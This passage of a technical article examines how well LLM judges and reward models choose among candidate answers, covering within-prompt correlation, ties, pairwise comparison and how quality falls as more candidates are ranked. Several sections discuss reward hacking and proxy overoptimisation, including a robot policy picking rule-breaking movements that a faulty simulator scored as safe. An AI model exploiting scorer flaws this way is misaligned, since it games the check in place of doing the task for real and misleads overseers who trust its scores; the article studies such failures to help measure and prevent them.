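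*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranked translation metrics with four different validation statistics. The source-only sentinel tied for last on three of them. On the fourth, it scored 0.26 and came 13th, ahead of several metrics that use the translation. That statistic must have compared translations of different texts, since the sentinel gives every translation of the same text the same score.

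To fix this, the paper takes pairs of translations of the same text and correlates the difference in their scores with the difference in their human ratings. If every prompt has the same number of answers and each pair counts in both orders, the result equals the within-prompt correlation.

The differences between prompts are still useful for other purposes, and can help a team build a harder test set, for example. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) used the source-only sentinel to predict which texts are hard to translate, and the sentinel did this better than word rarity, syntactic complexity or an LLM judge.

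How much the prompt averages inflate the global correlation depends on the data. Landesberg also examined 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong. In this data, 70% of the variance in the labels was within prompts. The global correlation was 0.38, lower than GPT-5's 0.47 on the Chatbot Arena prompts, but recovery was higher, at 30%.

The variance shares also show how much label errors can matter. Suppose random rating error within prompts makes up 8% of the labels' total variance. The labels' overall reliability would be 0.92, which looks excellent. But only 19% of the total variance lies within prompts, so error would make up 42% of the within-prompt variance. Even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would then have a within-prompt correlation with the labels of only √0.58, or 0.76.

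The paper doesn't give enough information to check this for the main benchmark. Landesberg used the labels stored with the data and does not say whether people or a model produced them, so some of the gap between GPT-5 and perfect selection may be due to label error. A team running its own audit can have a second rater label some of the answers and calculate reliability after subtracting each prompt's average.

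### What recovery to expect from a within-prompt correlation

In one idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that scores and labels for answers to the same prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the prompt's average. Then

label = ρ × score + error

where the error averages zero and is independent of the score.

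The top score among n answers is on average m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Because the error is independent of the score, it averages zero for the top-scoring answer too, and that answer's label averages ρ × m(n). Perfect choice would pick the highest label, which averages m(n), and random choice would get zero. Recovery is therefore

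ρ × m(n) / m(n) = ρ

Recovery does not depend on the number of answers. If labels within a prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points and ρ is 0.27, choosing perfectly among four answers gains 10.3 points and choosing with the judge gains 2.8. With sixteen answers, the gains are 17.7 and 4.8, so recovery is 27% in both cases. This assumes that the relationship between judge scores and labels stays the same at extremely high scores, which may not hold as the number of answers grows.

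Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts, and their results were close to this benchmark:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
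| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

All five are within about 6 points of the benchmark. With 500 prompts, recovery has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so all of these gaps could be chance. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5 had on the full set. It would be useful to know whether a related model produced the labels, since GPT-5.2 might then share that model's errors, and shared errors count as agreement.

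The benchmark can be far off on other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 came with 87% recovery in best-of-four. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, which has two answers per prompt, a correlation of 0.62 came with only 50% recovery. When Landesberg used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the labels, the small model GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but only 2% recovery.

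In Landesberg's table of thresholds for best-of-four, 50% recovery needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and 75% needs 0.76. The table also lists 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 recovered only 21% with a correlation of 0.27. The within-prompt correlation is good for rejecting weak judges early, but a team that has labelled all the candidates can calculate recovery directly instead of predicting it.

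### Ties between the top answers

GPT-5 could have used 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the labels were equal for only 16.1%. For 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the system nearly always picked at random from those tied answers.

This seems to happen because GPT-5 gave answers to the same prompt the same few scores, which a finer scale would not necessarily change. Landesberg attributes it to the coarse scale, but 20 levels would be enough if the judge spread its scores evenly over them. Four answers with independent, evenly spread scores would tie for first place only about 10% of the time. In Landesberg's simulation, going from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while going to 5 levels lowered it to 40.8%.

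Breaking the ties alone does not improve the choice much. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% on a sample of 500 prompts, but the share of correct picks rose by only three percentage points. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave most of this benefit with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Asking the judge to reason before scoring lowered its accuracy slightly, from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts. However, all the main results come from a single scoring prompt, and a detailed rubric might separate the answers better.

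Ties also affect a judge's reported agreement with the labels. On pairs of answers with different labels, GPT-5 scored the better answer higher 67.6% of the time when ties are excluded, but its accuracy falls to 55.2% when each tie counts as half right. The second figure is the relevant one for selection, because breaking a tie at random picks the better answer half the time. Excluding ties can make a judge look more accurate if it gives equal scores to answers that are hard to tell apart.

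*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) described the same problem in machine translation. It showed that existing versions of Kendall's tau had weaknesses in how they handled ties, which a metric could sometimes exploit. It proposed a form of pairwise accuracy that gives a metric credit for a tie when the human ratings also tie. Since many metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, the method also treats sufficiently small differences as ties. This is a fair way to compare metrics, but recognising that two answers are equally good doesn't help with best-of-n selection, since either choice is then fine.

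### Comparing answers in pairs

If the judge sees two answers together, it has to say which is better, or explicitly declare a tie. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using the same version of GPT-5 for both methods:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
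| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although their labels differed. When it compared these answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many answers it had scored equally. Its accuracy was 66% when the labels were close and 94% when they were far apart. The test set included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, so the recovery figures overstate how well the methods choose between similar answers, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

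It is less clear that this gain carries over to four answers. In one analysis, when Landesberg counted wins in the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% using separate scores. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons.

In a stricter test that included all six comparisons for each prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from separate scores and 12.3% from comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, because the judge read every answer three times. When Landesberg limited the number of comparisons to match the token use of separate scoring, recovery was 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5, still below separate scoring.

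One possible reason is that errors add up over several comparisons. If each comparison is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the best of four answers wins all three of its comparisons only 51% of the time. It can still come first with two wins, but it may then be tied with another answer.

The strict test is too small to settle which method is better. Recovery has a margin of error of about 16 points with 100 prompts and about 25 with 40, though comparing both methods on the same prompts removes some of this noise. Even a 25-point margin cannot explain why GPT-5 recovered 79.8% from separate scores here but only 21.0% in the main benchmark. The two tests probably used different candidates or labels, but the paper does not explain the difference. A team choosing between two answers has good reason to try direct comparison. A team choosing among four or more should test both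 methods on its own candidates at the same cost.

### Why the candidates must resemble those in use

The main data also contained a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. When Landesberg included these answers, GPT-5's global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and its agreement on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. GPT-5 was right on 98.2% of the pairs that contained an unhelpful answer, but it ranked the other four answers no better than before. Adding still more easy pairs raised the global correlation to 0.89.

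Recovery rose too, from 21.0% to 67.2%, so switching to a better statistic does not avoid this problem. In the earlier example of four answers with equal scores and true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, recovery is zero. Adding a fifth answer with a quality of 0.10 and a lower score from the judge reduces the average quality of random picks from 0.74 to 0.61. The judge's picks still average 0.74, so its recovery rises to 45%. If the deployed model never writes such bad answers, none of this gain will appear in deployment.

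Good answers can be especially hard to tell apart. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that translation metrics struggled to distinguish translations of the same source, above all when the translations were good. A team that validates its judge on answers from an older, weaker model may therefore overestimate how well the judge will choose between a new model's answers.

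Most best-of-n systems draw all their candidates from one model, whereas the main benchmark mixed models and system prompts. Landesberg ran a pilot closer to normal use. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2's verdicts served as the labels. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%.

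The pilot's 24 prompts are far too few to estimate recovery. If results vary from prompt to prompt as much as in the main benchmark, the margin of error is about 32 points. The pilot result is therefore consistent both with the 29% recovery we would expect from the within-prompt correlation and with a useless judge.

Selection can be harder still when the answers are long and differ only slightly. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which are language models that search for sources, use tools and write a report with citations. They had a language model insert one flaw at a chosen place in an agent's report or in the record of its steps. One edit, for example, swapped two citation numbers in a report. Two annotators checked that each edit introduced the intended flaw and no other major one. The benchmark has 472 pairs, each made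 up of an original and its flawed copy, and a judge passes if it scores the original strictly higher.

The best of the 14 judges passed the test on 45.7% of the pairs with reasoning flaws, 54.5% of those with tool-use flaws and 47.5% of those with flawed reports. These figures are not directly comparable with the 50% that guessing gives on ordinary pairs, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave most originals the same score as their flawed copies. When a judge is used to pick an answer, breaking such a tie at random would choose the original half the time.

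Ties are likely with this scoring method because a judge reads a long record and averages whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on a few criteria, so a single flawed step may not change any of them. Accuracy was much higher when judges scored only the affected step or passage. For reasoning flaws, it rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In practice, nobody knows in advance where the flaw is, so a system would have to score every step and combine the results, and scoring errors on the other steps could offset some of this gain.

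Wang and colleagues also had judges pick the original from a group with four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and it fell most when judges compared the agents' steps rather than their final reports. Some fall is inevitable, because the original must now outscore every alternative. A judge that preferred the original in 55% of pairs would pick it over five alternatives only 5% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, since the original has the same score in all of them, but accuracy on pairs still overstates how well a judge will choose from a group.

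The benchmark counts all failures equally. Missing an edit that changed "admits" to "admit" lowers a judge's score as much as missing an invented finding, although picking the answer with the grammatical error would hardly matter to a user. Recovery would give more weight to the invented finding, but calculating it requires labels for how bad each flaw is.

### Recalibration and a second evaluator

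If a judge's scores are too high or too bunched, a team may want to recalibrate them by fitting a curve that converts each score to the label it usually goes with. This helps the team estimate average quality, but it cannot improve selection if the curve always rises, because the answers stay in the same order. If three answers score 80, 85 and 90, and the curve converts these to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, the third answer is still picked. Answers with equal scores get equal converted values, so ties remain.

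Landesberg confirmed this with the five judges in the table above. Recalibration raised the global correlation by an average of 23%, because it made the relationship between scores and labels more linear. Recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points. A team that tracked only the correlation would have concluded that its judge had improved considerably.

A recalibration that also uses answer length can change the order, because two answers with the same score may get different values. In Landesberg's test, this raised recovery by 2.6 points on average but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Length broke many of the ties, with some gain over picking at random, but it also reversed some of the judge's correct choices. A team that adds such a feature should measure recovery on prompts it did not use to fit the curve.

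Another option is to send some prompts to a stronger and more expensive evaluator. Landesberg found that choosing prompts where the judge's top two scores are close was hardly better than choosing at random. Because 99% of the prompts have a tie for the top score, the gap is almost always zero and cannot show which prompts should go to the stronger evaluator.

It worked better to ask the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score and send the prompts with the widest intervals to the stronger evaluator. When that evaluator handled a quarter of 500 prompts, choosing them by interval width captured 26% of the extra gain that an ideal choice would have brought over a random one, while choosing them by the gap between the top scores captured 5%. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but their relative widths still helped to identify the prompts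 where a second opinion was worth getting.

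## How the result changes as more candidates are ranked

With four candidates, the winner is on average at the 80th percentile of the scorer's scores. With 256, it is on average at the 99.6th percentile. An audit at n = 4 includes very few answers that score this high, so a good result there does not carry over to n = 256.

Suppose a scorer gives its top score to the 1% of a policy's answers that are worthless and ranks all the others perfectly. It misranks only pairs with exactly one worthless answer, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of all pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-n picks a worthless answer whenever at least one of the n candidates is worthless, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

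To see the effect on quality, suppose the worthless answers have a true quality of 0 and the others average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The table's last column shows a much weaker scorer, with normally distributed errors, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a pairwise accuracy of 59%. It chooses among similar answers, none of them worthless.

| n | Chance of a worthless pick | Average quality, flawed scorer | Average quality, normal-error scorer |
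|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 57.9 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 8% | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 | 15% | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 38.6 | 56.3 |
| 256 | 92% | 6.0 | 57.6 |

At n = 4 the flawed scorer has a recovery of 79%, high enough that most teams would deploy it. Its results peak at n = 8, and by n = 64 it does worse than random choice. The normal-error scorer never does harm, because its recovery is the same at every n, but each added candidate helps less. Going from 64 to 256 candidates requires generating and scoring 192 more answers for a gain of 1.3 points.

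### Why a flaw stays hidden at small n

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n with a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the scores for their prompt, with u running from 0 to 1. The average quality of the pick is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Best-of-n weights each score percentile u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The top 1% of scores gets 4% of the weight at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64. A flaw that affects only the top-scoring share δ of answers can change average quality by at most n × δ times the full range of quality, so it is barely noticeable until n approaches 1/δ.

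Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. In the example, Q rises up to the 99th percentile and then drops to zero, so V(n) rises and then falls. To judge whether a large n is safe, a team should therefore look at the quality of the highest-scoring answers. Pairwise accuracy averages over the whole range of scores and gives the top 1% little weight.

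### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Whether a very high score still indicates a good answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An answer that scores 10 units above average could be an average answer with an error of 10, or an answer 1 unit better than average with an error of 9. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the second explanation is far more plausible. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely. This ratio approaches 1 as scores rise, so the highest scores are almost no evidence of quality.

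The t distribution is heavy-tailed, so the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to its level before selection if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality keeps rising.

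A KL penalty does not prevent this failure in reinforcement learning. If one in a million of the original policy's answers scores 10,000 or more, a new policy that produces such answers once in a thousand answers raises the average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.006.

Simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512 agree with the theory. Quality kept rising with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially. With the four heaviest-tailed t distributions, quality rose and then fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. A higher correlation delayed and lessened the fall but did not prevent it. With a t distribution of 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

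Accuracy also plateaus when the judge only passes or fails answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the limit from the judge's error rates. If 30% of answers are right and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 34% of all answers, and 79% of those are right. Best-of-n accuracy is close to 79% by n = 16, and more candidates can't raise it above that.

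Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for signs of heavy-tailed errors. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest gains, and these came from text that the policy would practically never write. These results are some reassurance against enormous scores, but they have little bearing on the 1% example, where every score can be within the usual range. The damage in that example comes from errors that depend on quality, because only worthless answers get the undeserved top score. Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

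### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Normal errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

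n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This is an approximation that leaves out the share of right answers, and the best n may differ somewhat from n*. It is also extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. Suppose right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0:

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | Accuracy on right-wrong pairs | n* |
|---|---|---|
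| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.4 | 72% | about 23 |

Here, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy separates a scorer that is safe at any practical number of candidates from one that starts to fail at about 23, though few teams would treat a difference that small as important.

The pattern seems common. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In a simulation of the same kind by Gui and colleagues, a scorer that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly still produced a decline.

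### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

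To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis, they used the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 for n = 4, 4.55 for n = 256 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

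reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both must be estimated separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 147 candidates, with a gain of 1.0. Four candidates give a gain of 0.64 and 60,000 give 0.66, so ranking 60,000 would be barely better than ranking four.

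Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. In their runs, a KL penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

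Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy's scores cannot explain a fall in the gold score as more candidates are ranked. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, because features such as length no longer correlate with quality in these answers. Their experiment does not measure error in the gold evaluator, which is itself a model and whose scores may differ from people's preferences.

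Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, although a simple quadratic in d had a similar error.

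### How many preference labels support how large an n

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers is normal with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and K is the limit on KL divergence. They prove that the gain can be no larger than

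σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the policy cannot move far enough to use what the labels reveal. Once K exceeds the second term, the labels contain no further information to exploit, and more optimisation only adds risk. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, this means that ten times as many labels can support roughly ten times as many candidates.

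The attainable gain grows much more slowly, with the square root of log M. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40% if the gain were exactly proportional to that root.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, so that proxy's results do not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M).

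The evidence for the safe KL limit is weaker, because these fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on how K should grow comes from the theory. With p = 0.1 and 10,000 labels, the theory implies that increasing n stops helping somewhere between about 37 and 5,400, depending on whether one uses the paper's lower or upper bound. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. The formula can help a team guess how its limit will change if it collects more labels, but the team still has to measure the limit.

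### Choosing n on labelled data

The simplest remedy is to stop before quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the point beyond which more optimisation no longer raises true reward, and proposes tuning each selection method to that point. One of these methods, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt, so tuning sets the average number instead of a fixed n.

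Gui and colleagues tested a cap on n using public data with 32 answers per prompt and correctness labels. They ran 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 cases in total. In each case, they used half the prompts to check whether the four highest-scoring answers were right less often than the average answer. If so, they chose the value of n that worked best on that half and measured the result on the other half.

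Over all the data, only six of the 65 cases had such a bad top end, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B did best there with two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, even two candidates were worse than one. Compared with always using 32 candidates, capping the number gained 0.9 points on average over all the cases and 9.2 points in those six.

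The check was almost perfect at identifying the cases where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well. They scored 0.983 and 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result differs from the 1% example because these failures affected the top eighth of the scores, which is wide enough to lower ranking accuracy too. Thirty-two answers per prompt are too few to show much about a flaw in the top 1%. Using only the spread of the scores, which requires no labels, gave 0.355, worse than guessing.

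Yano and colleagues propose a method that decides without labels when to stop generating candidates. It generates and scores candidates one at a time and fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treating the higher one as the scores of right answers and the lower one as the scores of wrong answers. If the lower distribution is wider, the method estimates n* from the formula above and stops once it has generated that many candidates, but never before 32.

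With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model prone to such declines, stopping early gave better accuracy than ordinary best-of-n on the affected problems and used fewer candidates. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising. The method assumes that higher-scoring answers are mostly right, and a small error in a standard deviation can change n* tenfold. It is a reasonable way to save computation once a team has checked the scorer, but it cannot replace that check.

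### Soft selection and choosing from a top group

Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(b × score), where b controls how strongly it favours high scores. If four candidates score 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 and b is 2, their chances of being picked are 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. If b is 8, the top candidate's chance rises to 98%. The random choice is meant to keep one overrated answer from deciding the result by itself.

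In the 1% example, soft selection helps less than a smaller n. Suppose the worthless answers score 4 standard deviations above the average and there are 256 candidates. With b at 1 per standard deviation, soft selection picks a worthless answer about 23% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary best-of-n. It raises average quality from 6 to about 46, which is still below the 49.5 from choosing at random. No value of b gives more than about 52, while ordinary best-of-n with eight candidates gives 59.3.

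*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a regularised version of best-of-N. The system generates N candidates, keeps the best-scoring N/M, and returns one of those at random. With 256 candidates and M = 8, it picks at random from the top 32. In the 1% example, about 2.6 of those 32 are worthless, so the risk of returning a worthless answer is 8%, the same as for best-of-eight. Average quality is about 61, slightly better than best-of-eight, but the method needs 32 times as many answers.

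This fits Sriraman and Block's proven results on how often the chosen answer beats a typical one. For ordinary best-of-n, their bound on the loss from scoring errors grows roughly in proportion to N times the share of pairs the scorer gets wrong. In the regularised version, M replaces N, so extra candidates no longer add risk, but the team needs labelled data to choose M. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best any method can guarantee by this measure, and they expect it to remain the usual choice.

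In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection directly on simulated robot tasks with safety rules. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then added errors to the predictions, such as noise in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

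Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. On some tasks, however, safe completion fell sharply. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, safe completion with noisy positions fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, though each setting had only ten episodes.

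Rejecting every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe did not prevent unsafe choices. In an analysis of saved decisions with noisy positions, this method chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. With more candidates, the system found more movements that the simulator predicted to be safe and that scored well but broke a rule.

Soft selection at n = 75 gave modest improvements:

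| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes and has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the right-hand column shows the best of four settings, so part of the improvement may be luck. The best setting differed between the three errors. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights of safety and progress. This helped in one group of tasks, but when the arm responded too weakly, it reduced safe completion and increased rule violations.

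### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, lowering the scores of unusual answers should help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the internal representation that one layer of the reward model computes for ordinary answers from the policy. The network's error on a new candidate indicates how unfamiliar that answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from each candidate's score and pick the candidate with the highest result.

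They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tried it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
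|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. But on the two harder ones, picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. A team that saw this result should probably replace the reward model. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model overrated a wrong answer that also lacked the required final line, while the penalty favoured a correct answer in the usual format.

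The penalty might not help in the 1% example. The small network learns from the policy's own answers, so if 1% of those are worthless in the same way, it may learn to treat them as familiar. The penalty could also rule out an unusual but excellent solution.

### Drawing the curve and deciding where to stop

A team can estimate the whole curve of true quality against n from one pool of labelled answers. For each prompt, it sorts the K answers from lowest to highest score. If it drew n of them at random, the probability that the answer at position j would be the highest-scoring one is

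C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each label by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality at that n. Suppose four answers have labels of 30, 50, 90 and 40, in order of increasing score. Expected quality is 52.5 at n = 1, 58.3 at n = 2, 52.5 at n = 3 and 40 at n = 4. If several answers have the same score, the team replaces each of their labels with the group's average. It then averages the curves over all prompts.

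Labelling 256 answers to each of 300 prompts would take 76,800 labels. Scoring all the answers but labelling only the winner (the highest-scoring answer) among each prompt's first 1, first 4, first 16, first 64 and all 256 would take at most 1,500. If the difference in quality between two winners for the same prompt has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference over 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

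The team should also label the two or three highest-scoring answers in each batch of 256. In the 1% example, most of these would be worthless, so the team would notice the flaw after labelling answers to a few prompts.

The highest point of a measured curve is partly luck, so the team should choose n on half the prompts and measure the gain on the other half. If the curve is nearly flat around its peak, the smallest n in the flat part uses the least compute and exposes the system to fewer rare flaws. The team should not go beyond the largest n it has tested, even if the curve is still rising, because a flaw that appears in one answer in a thousand affects only 3% of picks at n = 32 but 63% at n = 1,000.

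The curve applies only to the policy, prompts and scorer that produced it, and even the format of the scorer's input can matter. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 8B reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the model received the question and the answer, accuracy was highest at n = 64 and showed no clear decline by n = 256. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256. Accuracy showed no clear decline when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the change of format may have caused much of the decline in the answer-only test.

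## Reward model benchmarks and how well they predict results

A team can choose from dozens of open reward models, but labelling enough answers to audit them all would be expensive. Public benchmarks come with answers that are already collected and labelled. They help the team choose only if reward models with higher benchmark scores also pick better answers or train better policies.

### RewardBench and its successors

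Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). A reward model gets a point whenever it scores the preferred answer higher. Its final score is its average accuracy across the four categories, and random guessing gives 50%.

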